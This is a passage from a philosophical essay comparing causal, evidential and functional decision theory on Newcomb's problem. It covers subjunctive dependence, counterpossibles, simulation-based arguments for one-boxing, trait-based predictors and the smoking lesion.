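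This does show a difference between the cases, but a defender of CDT can accept it. The first contract is valuable because it affects a prediction the predictor hasn't made yet. Once the prediction is made, the CDT agent will say it is too late to influence it. So the argument doesn't show that the difference should still matter to someone standing in front of the boxes.

Under FDT, an exact twin, a predictor that simulates you and a driver who can read your intentions all pose the same kind of problem. Running your algorithm and predicting its output are equivalent as long as the prediction depends on the function that determines your choice. A prediction based only on a trait that correlates with your choice is not equivalent, however strong the correlation.

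### How much has to be shared

Soares argued in his exchange with Carlsmith that the part you share with another party can be much smaller than a whole mind. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and you place a bet based on the answer. Later, somebody uses another calculator to check whether 1,331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes the same division as one step. It would be odd to attribute your bet to the longer calculation, since the two calculations share only the division. Soares compares his whole self to the longer calculation and his decision procedure to the division, so a predictor only has to get that procedure right to know whether he will one-box.

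He also gives the example of a stag hunt, in which two players do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts the stag alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Two strangers may recognise the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same choice. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, their pictures would probably differ, because what they drew would depend on many personal details they don't share. Soares concludes that the calculation the players share in the stag hunt controls them both, and that neither player controls the other.

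An exact copy shares all of your reasoning, but a predictor like Omicron shares only a small part of it, so she can match your choice of boxes but not your drawings. FDT gives the copy and the predictor equal weight where both match you.

How small the shared part can be also depends on how you decide. Soares has settled on a rule, so a predictor needs to know little about him beyond that rule. He accepts that much more of a person's thinking affects the choice when she is torn over Newcomb's problem and may be swayed by an argument she has just heard. A predictor would have to know much more about her to predict her well.

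Most predictors will only approximate the part they need, and it is unclear how good the approximation has to be. In an earlier version of their paper, Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm. They say FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody has yet provided one.

### Changing the source code

In the forum post *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, Casper proposed a different definition of subjunctive dependence. He was responding to the philosopher William MacAskill's point that a predictor can do well without using anything equivalent to your decision procedure.

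Casper asks you to imagine designing an agent and choosing its source code. In his sense, a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever code you chose. Suppose the predictor expects brown-eyed agents to take one box. You could give a brown-eyed agent code that always takes both, which would break the correlation between eye colour and choice, so that correlation doesn't count. Now suppose the predictor has watched the agent play earlier rounds and inferred what sort of code it has. With different code, the agent would have played those rounds differently and the predictor would have inferred something else. This correlation would still hold, so it counts, even though the predictor never computes the agent's function.

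Casper thought that this second predictor fell outside the original definition. A reader replied that it didn't, because the agent's earlier choices came from the same decision procedure as its current one. The reader has a point, and the two definitions give the same answer in this case, but Casper's is easier to apply. To decide whether the driver's reading of your face counts, you ask whether she would have seen a different expression if your decision procedure had been different.

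Casper's definition comes with the view that questions about what to choose are really questions about what source code to run, and that using CDT to select the code gives you FDT. One commenter objected that an agent doesn't choose its algorithm, only what its fixed algorithm will output. Suppose a being called Alpha rewards only agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order. Such code would be useful if you were going to meet Alpha, but picking alphabetically still wouldn't be a rational way to decide. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, which covers AI safety research, was positive about the definition but noted that FDT is also supposed to apply to humans, who have no control over their source code.

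These objections are stronger against Casper's view of what decision theory is about than against his test, because you can ask what the driver would have seen if you had been a different sort of person without believing that you can become that person now.

### Supposing the impossible

The most serious objection to FDT is that it has an agent suppose something mathematically impossible when she sets the output of her decision function. If the function outputs "one box" for a certain input, it does so as a matter of mathematics. It could no more output "two boxes" for that input than 6,288 + 1,048 could equal something other than 7,336. Yet FDT evaluates two-boxing by supposing that the function does output "two boxes". Philosophers call a supposition that could not have been true a counterpossible.

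The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, gave three reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* to doubt that anyone knows how to reason this way.

His first concerns proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number will accept whatever follows, including the contradiction that completes the proof. If FDT's suppositions work like this, anything follows from them. For example, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

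The second is about probability. An agent who makes the supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic may imply that the supposition is false. Her probabilities are then incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce about when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

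Third, FDT's supposition is extremely general. We have some idea how to reason about what would have happened if a particular event had gone differently, but this supposition covers every occasion on which anybody uses the function. Schwarz imagines that you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT advises you to have the child. One reader replied that your father's choice can't have been the same as yours, because his existence didn't depend on it the way yours does. Schwarz answered that he had supposed only that you have reason to believe the choices were the same.

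Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians have long reasoned about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is. An FDT agent also needs to answer only fairly narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output.

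The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful than it seems. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as possible. An FDT agent can do the same only until she has worked out what she will do. After that, she has to evaluate an output that she is almost certain her function doesn't give.

The graph is a better defence. Setting the output changes only what lies downstream, so it doesn't follow that the box contains round squares. But someone still has to draw the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Judea Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz's first worry therefore doesn't undermine the calculations for the twin or the simulating predictor, where it is fairly obvious which arrows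 to draw. It is more serious for the driver, because people who accept FDT can disagree about whether her judgement belongs downstream.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has a similar problem, because a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. Soares generalizes the argument in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in 2017. A deterministic algorithm that compares several options will choose only one of them, so it must imagine some impossible things. Soares thinks CDT picks the wrong impossibilities to imagine when accurate predictors are around.

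Schwarz disputes the charge against CDT. He suggests that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs "one box" too, not that it outputs "two boxes" while you somehow do the opposite. He adds that the versions of CDT from Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't appeal to impossible propositions when they evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's probably doesn't.

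Schwarz seems to have the stronger argument. A deterministic machine with the same code and input can't give a different output unless something goes wrong. But one line of the code could have been different, or a cosmic ray could have struck the circuit. No such change would give a mathematical function a different value. CDT can therefore consider only situations that are possible but not actual, while FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, has to consider impossible ones.

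Part of their complaint still holds. If you imagine choosing differently while holding the prediction fixed, you may be imagining that the predictor was wrong. This is unlikely but possible if she is right 99% of the time. If you are certain she is never wrong, you are basing your decision on a situation you know isn't yours. That is strange but not contradictory. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the prediction should vary with your choice, which is what CDT and FDT disagreed about to begin with.

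Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. This could have been true, and it is close to Casper's question about source code. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because they would still have to explain why everyone who predicts her would have predicted something else. But if a predictor has studied her, the explanation is simply that the predictor would have had different evidence if she had been different.

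The case of a twin is more difficult. If somebody copied your twin from you, she would have been different if you had been a different kind of agent before the copying. But if the two of you came to reason alike independently, like the calculators that humans and aliens built on opposite sides of the universe, she would have stayed the same even if you had been different. Schwarz's supposition would then give you a reason to one-box against a predictor who has studied you, but no reason to cooperate with your twin. FDT recommends giving up the thousand in both cases, and it needs the impossible supposition to reach that answer for the independent twin.

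## The simulation argument: if you are being run, you may be the simulation

FDT recommends one-boxing against a simulating predictor because you and the simulation compute the same function. Another argument for one-boxing doesn't require supposing anything impossible. If the predictor runs you, she creates a second being in front of the same two boxes, and you can't tell which one you are. If you are the simulation, your choice causes her to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Because you might be the simulation, CDT can recommend one-boxing, although it still recommends two-boxing against a predictor who forecasts your choice without running anything like you. FDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor only reasons about what your decision procedure will choose, so the simulation argument is the first view on which running you matters in itself.

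### Two beings in front of the boxes

In his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Under this definition, a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

Aaronson then argues that an accurate predictor has to run such a simulation, because your choice could depend on anything you know. For example, you might get annoyed with the predictor, remember a patronising counsellor at summer camp, count the letters in the names that come to mind, and take one box because the total is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to reproduce your memories and your whole train of thought. (Whether accurate prediction requires simulation is a separate question.) You can't prove that you are the original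 by pinching yourself, because the simulation will do the same.

Radford Neal had the same idea independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he mentions a paper on it from twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. His argument relies on functionalism about consciousness, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If so, a detailed enough simulation of your thoughts is a second conscious being, and you can't tell from your experience that you aren't it.

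Neal thinks this also answers the story of the friend who has seen inside the boxes and would always advise you to take both. If you are the simulation, your friend may not exist in your world. If she does, and she understands the situation, she will advise you to take one box.

### How CDT comes to recommend one box

Twenty years later, Neal worked out the argument in more detail. Suppose that, whichever of the two you are, you want the original person to get as much money as possible. Her winnings then depend on your choice as follows:

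| | You are the original; the simulation took one box | You are the original; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the original will take one box | You are the simulation; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, and one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 in the last two. Neither choice dominates, so CDT has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. If your credence (your degree of belief) in being the simulation is one half, the expected gain from one-boxing is

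0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The predictor's reliability, R, doesn't appear in this calculation. Your credence that you are the simulation could also be far lower than one half, and one-boxing would still be better. If that credence is p, one-boxing is better whenever p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000, which holds for any p above 1/1,001.

EDT also recommends one-boxing here, and Neal calculates its advantage as $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice CDT's figure, because EDT includes what your choice indicates about the other instance of you as well as what one instance causes.

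Neal therefore recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates you and both if she sorts people into categories, and he thinks CDT gives the right answer in both cases. He admits that the first case may not be a Newcomb problem, since the usual statement requires you to know that the boxes in front of you are already filled. He thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible on that stricter reading. Whether the case is called a Newcomb problem doesn't affect what you should do if you know that the predictor has simulated you.

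The argument doesn't extend to every copy. In Carlsmith's example of the two selfish AI systems, even if you don't know which one you are, sending the million doesn't cause the other system to send you anything, so CDT still recommends keeping the thousand. Uncertainty about who you are changes CDT's recommendation only if you and the copy care about the same person's winnings, as Neal assumes you and the simulation do. On this view, CDT can therefore recommend different choices when you face a simulating predictor and when you face a selfish twin, even though both cases involve running your procedure.

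### A predictor who simulates you half the time

Few predictors are perfect, and it isn't obvious how likely you are to be a simulation when the predictor is only fairly good. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for beliefs about who you are that would lead CDT to choose the policy you would have wanted to commit to in advance. They judge policies in advance as EDT would, by how well you could expect to do if you followed them.

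One of their examples is a predictor who is right 75% of the time. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. You can think of this predictor as tossing a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the box at random. If it lands tails, she simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. For a one-boxer, the chance of a full box is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, which matches her 75% accuracy.

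You might now be in any of three positions: the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation after tails. Dividing your credence among them raises the same question as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" say that she learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. In the predictor case, that leaves 1/2 for tails, which you split equally between the original and the simulation, so your credence that you are the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three positions a credence of 1/3.

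At Newcomb's stakes, CDT recommends one-boxing on either answer. The expected gain is $249,250 with a credence of 1/4 and about $332,667 with a credence of 1/3. If the opaque box could hold at most $2,500, one-boxing would still be better in advance, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. A thirder facing the boxes would also one-box, because 1/3 × $2,500 is more than 2/3 × $1,000. A halfer would take both boxes, because 1/4 × $2,500 is less than 3/4 × $1,000.

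This is why Cooper and colleagues build on the thirder's rule. In its general form, Generalised Thirding, your credence in being at a given point is proportional to the expected number of times you will be there. A policy passes CDT's test if, expecting to follow it everywhere else, you have no reason to depart from it at your current point. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, if the only other parties who depend on you are exact copies of you, the policy that is best when chosen in advance always passes this test when you use these credences.

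### Dependence functions and three simulations

Cooper and colleagues go beyond exact copies by describing each of the other parties with a dependence function F. If you cooperate with probability p, the other party cooperates with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For the 75% predictor, where the predictor cooperates by filling the box, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

Their main example is a twin prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and Theodora, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2. Theodora decides twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive, so that each time

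F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, each of Theodora's decisions goes the same way with a probability of only 5/6.

Dorothea can reproduce this function exactly by imagining that, at each of the two decisions, Theodora runs three simulations of her, then follows the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. By Generalised Thirding, Dorothea's credence is 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the simulations.

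Her expected payoff in advance is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². The policies that matter compare as follows:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff in advance | Passes CDT's test? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Always cooperating fails because a single simulation can't change the majority if the other two will certainly cooperate. Dorothea would gain nothing by cooperating if she were a simulation, and would lose 2 if she were the real Dorothea. Always defecting passes for the same reason. At 0.36 and 0.88, the possible gain and loss are equal, so she has no reason to prefer either act.

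Both the best policy and the worst one pass the test. This is an important limit on the approach, because the theorems show only that CDT permits the best policy, not that following CDT will lead you to choose it.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly if and only if the function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, without negative coefficients. Theodora's function qualifies once it is written in terms of both p and 1 − p. The function 4p(1 − p) doesn't. A party with this function is certain to cooperate when p is ½ and certain to defect when p is 0. But even when p is ½, any finite number of simulated choices might all be "defect". The party would then have to defect, because someone who always defects would produce the same choices, so the party couldn't be certain to cooperate at ½.

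If the function is continuous (has no sudden jumps), enough simulations can approximate it as closely as you like. The best policies for the approximate problems then approach the best policies for the real one. In a second version of the example, Theodora's probability of cooperating involves √(0.8p + 0.1), which no finite number of simulations can match exactly. Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate, and with enough simulations this is the only policy that passes CDT's test.

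If the function also has a slope everywhere, Dorothea doesn't need to imagine any simulations. A rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding sets her credence in being each party partly by how strongly that party responds to small changes in her policy. In the square-root version, one choice of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora at one of her two decisions. Cooperating then gains 3 × 0.2 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 1/6. The policy that is best in advance always passes CDT's test under this rule too.

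The method fails when the dependence function jumps. It jumps in Nozick's original problem, where the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if you choose at random. Lowering your probability of one-boxing from 1 to 0.999999 would therefore empty the box. A predictor who sampled a thousand simulated choices would almost always see a thousand one-box choices at either probability, so sampling can't reproduce such a rule.

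Cooper and colleagues also prove that changing the account of self-locating belief can't make the method work in general. They require only that the account has you give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, expect the copy to be more likely to do whatever you do if you are that copy, and give no credence to situations that can't arise. For at least one problem with a jump, the only best policy fails CDT's test under every account that meets these conditions. The results also require each party's separate choices to be independent once their probabilities are fixed.

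This generalisation removes the original reason for treating simulations differently. A dependence function describes how the other party's behaviour varies with yours, but not why. If a predictor used your genes and had the same function as one who simulated you, the mathematics would be identical and CDT would recommend the same policies. Someone who thinks running the algorithm matters has to add that you should believe you might be the other party only when that party really runs you. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction even if the other party doesn't run you, because the prediction will match whatever you do.

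### One effect at a time

The simulation argument and FDT both recommend one-boxing against a predictor who simulates you, but they describe your influence differently. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument you affect either your physical act or the prediction, never both. In FDT, setting the output of your decision function affects both. With a perfect simulation, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 under FDT, and half that for each of the two instances under the simulation argument.

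The difference matters more when there are several simulations. Neal considers a predictor whose simulations are unreliable, so she runs three and goes with the majority. If you take one box with probability p, each simulation will use the same probability but make its own random choice. The chance that most of them take one box is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the original's expected winnings are highest when p is about 0.99983. They are then eight cents higher than if you always took one box.

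An instance that doesn't know which of the four it is can arrive at the same figure. There is a 1/4 chance that it is the original, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that it is a simulation, but its vote then matters only if the other two split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing therefore gains

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983. If p is any higher, the other simulations are so likely to agree that taking the extra thousand is the better bet.

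Neal concludes that we shouldn't regard you and your simulations as one person who necessarily makes a single choice. Neal is right that the choices can differ, since they depend on random results. But this doesn't count against FDT if your decision function can output a probability, which all four instances then share.

FDT has an advantage here. If p is 0, the same formula gives −$250, so certain two-boxing also passes CDT's test. An agent who expects every simulation to take both boxes can't change the majority on her own, and ends up with $1,000. An FDT agent compares whole policies and chooses p = 0.99983. This problem doesn't arise with only one simulation, because that simulation's choice always decides the prediction.

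The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case shows the same contrast at higher stakes. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) uses it against FDT. You face two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if the predictor expected you to go right. She made her prediction by simulating you, a method that fails once in a trillion trillion times. You can see the bomb, and she has left a note saying she predicted you would go right. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because people who would take it almost never find a bomb there.

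Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb and a note, ends as soon as it chooses, and cares only about the original. If you expect to go right, you are as likely to be the original as the simulation, and you shouldn't risk death to save $100. But if you expect to go left, the simulation would have gone left too, so the original would almost never see a bomb. Seeing one should then make you nearly certain that you are the simulation, and going left protects the original. With Generalised Thirding, both policies pass CDT's test, so the simulation argument makes FDT's recommendation to go left look less reckless but doesn't require you to follow it.

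### Simulations that aren't conscious

Suppose somebody tells you that the predictor's simulation reproduces your behaviour but has no experiences. You know that you are conscious, so it seems you can rule out being the simulation. Neal accepts this, and thinks that if such "zombie" simulations are possible, you should treat them like prediction from categories and take both boxes. His recommendation therefore depends on whether functionalism is true.

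Aaronson's answer about pinching yourself can also be given to someone who argues that they must be the original because they are conscious. The simulation will go through the same reasoning, announce that it is conscious and take both boxes, so the original will find the opaque box empty. This shows that the reasoning loses money, but causal decision theorists already accept that two-boxers usually leave with less. A better reply is that your judgement that you are conscious comes from processes in your brain, which the simulation reproduces. If those processes would produce the same judgement whether or not it was true, the judgement is poor evidence that you are the original. This reply will not convince people who think that we know our own experiences more directly than through such judgements.

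If you can identify with anything that functions as you do, you avoid the question of consciousness, but it becomes unclear what you are uncertain about. If the simulation has no experiences, wondering whether you are the simulation could mean wondering which physical process this piece of reasoning belongs to, but it can't mean wondering whose experiences these are. This idea of "you" assumes much less, and is close to the one behind FDT.

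Counting conscious beings can also be difficult, and if you give a credence of one half to being the simulation, you are assuming that there are two beings you might be. Neal asks whether an AI program running on two computers, in identical artificial surroundings, would be two conscious beings or one. If you say two, you have to decide whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch errors, also produces two. Neal leaves this open.

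### Selfish simulations

The argument also works only if the simulation wants the original to be rich. The simulation will probably stop existing soon after it chooses, and it will never spend the money. Neal agrees that if you would not care about the original if you were the simulation, you should decide as if you were the original. CDT then recommends two-boxing and EDT one-boxing, as usual.

When a commenter raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson replied that your goal is still, by assumption, to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, similarly describes the real and simulated you as tethered together, with common interests. Neal (2006) notes that you might have planned to give the money to charity, in which case it makes no difference which of you collects it.

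Neal later argued that the idea of a purely selfish simulation may be incoherent. You change from minute to minute, so if you cared only about yourself and not about people very like you, you would have no reason to care about your own future. Neal also thinks it would be bizarre to have no sympathy for someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to yours, especially when you might be that person.

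The comparison with your future self is less persuasive than the appeal to sympathy. Your future self will remember today, but the original will never remember anything the simulation thought, so you could reasonably care about your future self and not about the original. Still, the argument works even if you have very little sympathy for the original. If you are equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and you value the original's money at a fraction c of your own, one-boxing is better at these stakes when c is above 0.001.

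With a smaller prize, selfishness matters more. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, c would have to be above 0.1. FDT doesn't require this sympathy, because even a selfish original benefits from having a decision procedure that outputs "one box".

### Agents that can tell which they are

Suppose the predictor stamps the original's hand but forgets to stamp the simulation's, and the agent knows this. A CDT agent who cares about the original's winnings will take one box when she sees no stamp and both boxes when she sees one, so the original will leave with $1,001,000. An FDT agent will choose the same way, because the predictor learned her output only for the input "no stamp", so her output for "stamp" affects what she takes but not the prediction.

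But the predictor will have been wrong. If you know she is reliable about people who reason as you do, you also have reason to think her simulations don't contain obvious clues. So the case is more a limit on how the argument can apply than an objection to it.

Twins are a harder case, because they can reliably match each other and still know who they are. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who play a prisoner's dilemma wearing different coloured shoes. If you give credence only to being someone who sees what you see, you know which twin you are, and CDT recommends defecting. They therefore allow you to give credence to being the other twin despite the shoes. CDT can then recommend cooperating, but this credence is hard to accept as an ordinary belief about who you are. FDT can recommend cooperating without it, if shoe colour doesn't affect how either twin decides.

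A related dispute is whether a problem is a fair test of decision theories if its predictor simulates an agent that follows one particular theory. Suppose a predictor tells everyone that she simulated an agent following timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, in this same problem, and filled the opaque box if that agent took one box. A TDT agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent knows that it isn't the simulation, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

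One proposed escape is for TDT agents to notice small differences. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment containing each one's name, and the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob knows he wasn't simulated, so he takes both boxes. Critics worry that programs that tell themselves apart this easily would also defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, as two CliqueBots with different comments would.

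Defenders reply that Bob should ask whether Alice faces the same problem he does, not just whether she runs the same code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each program sees an opponent that is identical apart from a comment. Their situations are symmetrical, so both should cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, Alice's choice affects what Bob gets, but his choice doesn't affect what she gets. Alice is also reading about a simulation of herself, while Bob is reading about a simulation of somebody else.

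This seems a good answer for Bob, but it doesn't help Alice, who still gets $1,000 less than he does. The predictor could also say only that she picked the program at random from a range of TDT agents. Then none of those agents could rule out being the simulation.

This weakness isn't unique to TDT, though. If the predictor instead simulated a CDT agent that cared about the original's winnings, the simulation argument would lead that agent to take one box. Real CDT agents would do the same and get $1,000,000, while a TDT agent would know it wasn't the simulation, so it could take both boxes and get $1,000 more.

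## Predictors that use traits instead of reasoning

If a predictor looks only at your genes or place of birth, the simulation argument gives you no reason to one-box. FDT also gives you none if the trait is linked to your choice through something other than your decision function. EDT may still give you one. If people with a certain gene tend to one-box and the predictor fills the box for them, your one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, much as it would be if the predictor had consulted a copy of you. Whether the two kinds of evidence are alike depends on what you know about yourself and about the predictor's method.

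### Forecasting by group

Neal wanted a Newcomb problem that somebody could set up with present-day technology. His predictor sorts people into groups, finds out how often the members of each group take one box, and forecasts accordingly. In one of his examples there are two groups. Out of every 1,000 people, they choose as follows:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
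| Group B (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

The obvious method is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in group A and one-boxing for everyone in group B. The predictor would then be right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To be equally accurate about both, she has to randomise. If she instead forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of group A, and still for everyone in group B, she will be right about 77% of each. If you know only that figure, the expected payoff under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

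To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive her first subjects. People may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, so she has to convince these subjects that she is already accurate, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants. If she can't predict the subjects' choices as accurately as she claimed, she starts again with new subjects and a lower claim. Once she can predict as accurately as she claims, she can tell later participants the truth. Neal thinks nobody is likely to do this, but the obstacles are practical and ethical, and the scheme doesn't require an alien or a supercomputer.

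Her overall accuracy still has to apply to you. Neal states the condition as

P(correct | you take one box, B) = P(correct | you take both, B) = R

where B is everything you know, including how she makes her predictions and how your deliberation has gone so far.

The condition fails in the example if you know your own group and how she treats it, because your choice was evidence about the box only by being evidence about your group. In group A, the opaque box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever you do, so EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000. In group B, the box is certainly full, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more.

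If you know your group but not how its members usually choose, your own choice is still some evidence about what they do, and so about what she predicted. Neal calculates what you should believe in several such cases with two groups and a predictor who is right 70% of the time. If the groups are the same size and you know no more about one than about the other, your probability that she is right stays at 70%. If you know you belong to a group with only a fifth of the population, it falls to about 63%, because she can reach 70% overall while doing worse with the smaller group. It falls to about 56% in a case where you have a characteristic that she doesn't use and that only a fifth of people share. All three figures are above EDT's threshold of 50.05%, so EDT can still recommend one-boxing against a trait-based predictor when you know a fair amount about yourself.

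### The student who knew too much

Neal uses a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) to show how the condition can fail. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, makes the predictions for a game show. A working parent of three takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The next contestant is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant's choice. She says Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, pleased to have won something.

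The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal thinks the joke fails. The student knows what philosophy students usually choose and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Under both EDT and CDT, someone who can see that the box is empty should take the $1,000, so the two theories no longer disagree.

Suppose instead that she has only just started the course and doesn't know what her classmates think. Her own choice might then be evidence of how philosophy students tend to choose. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that she is typical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

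The more the student learns about a trait-based method, the closer she may come to knowing its forecast. A simulating predictor doesn't have this weakness. If she learned that Cassandra had run an exact simulation of her, she would have a better reason to expect the forecast to match her choice, but she would know no more about what was in the box.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

In the smoking lesion problem, EDT seems to recommend not smoking, since smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a chapter by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, replaces the lesion with a gene variant and says almost everyone thinks this advice is wrong.

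Defenders of EDT often reply that EDT doesn't imply this advice. If the lesion works by making you want to smoke, you will notice the desire, which they call a "tickle". The desire is evidence that you have the lesion. Once you have taken it into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Noticing the tickle has the same effect as knowing your group in Neal's example.

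Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the general definition. A fact T screens off a state S from an act A if

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

so that, given T, the act carries no further information about the state.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has such a fact available, namely what she believes and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the cause by performing the act. If Eells is right, EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has when she finishes deliberating, which may differ from the ones she started with.

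Neal wonders whether the tickle defence is too clever, and whether people who say you should smoke are just reasoning causally. He also describes a version of the lesion that the tickle defence doesn't cover, in which everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers, yet smokers get cancer more often. The lesion must therefore affect how people decide, perhaps by making CDT seem convincing. It gives you no special desire that you could notice, and you find out which decision rule you follow by following it.

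Eells thought this was impossible among rational people, because they would all use the correct rule whether or not they had the lesion. Neal replies that the arguments over Newcomb's problem show that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. Ahmed objected instead that a lesion that causes smoking would also have to cause it in people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT don't conflict for those people, so the lesion couldn't be working through their choice between the two. This is a good objection to the usual story, but Neal avoids it by supposing that everybody knows about the correlation.

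The version with decision rules is more relevant here, because people facing the boxes all want money and know the payoffs, and differ mainly in how they reason about the problem. If the predictor only measures your first inclination, noticing that inclination may be enough to screen off her forecast. If she detects something that also affects how you respond to arguments, you may have to finish deliberating before you know what she detected.

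Philosophers also dispute whether finishing deliberation is enough to make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger accepts Brian Skyrms's objection that deliberation, as Eells and Jeffrey understood it, doesn't reliably do this. He proposes a different model in which the two theories agree in more cases and conflict only when an agent "expects not to be fully effective".

### Can anything screen off a copy?

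Ahmed applied the same test to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and her partner share a mechanism of deliberation that involves some chance. Ahmed argues that even if Alice knows her initial beliefs and desires, and every inclination she has had while deliberating, this knowledge doesn't screen off her partner's choice from her own. She would also need to know which choice the mechanism produces, and she can find that out only by deciding.

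This is easy to prove for an exact copy in identical surroundings, because you are certain that the copy will do whatever you do. Given any fact about yourself that leaves both of your options open, the probability that the copy cooperates is still 1 if you cooperate and 0 if you defect. A tickle, however detailed, can't change these probabilities unless it already tells you what you will do.

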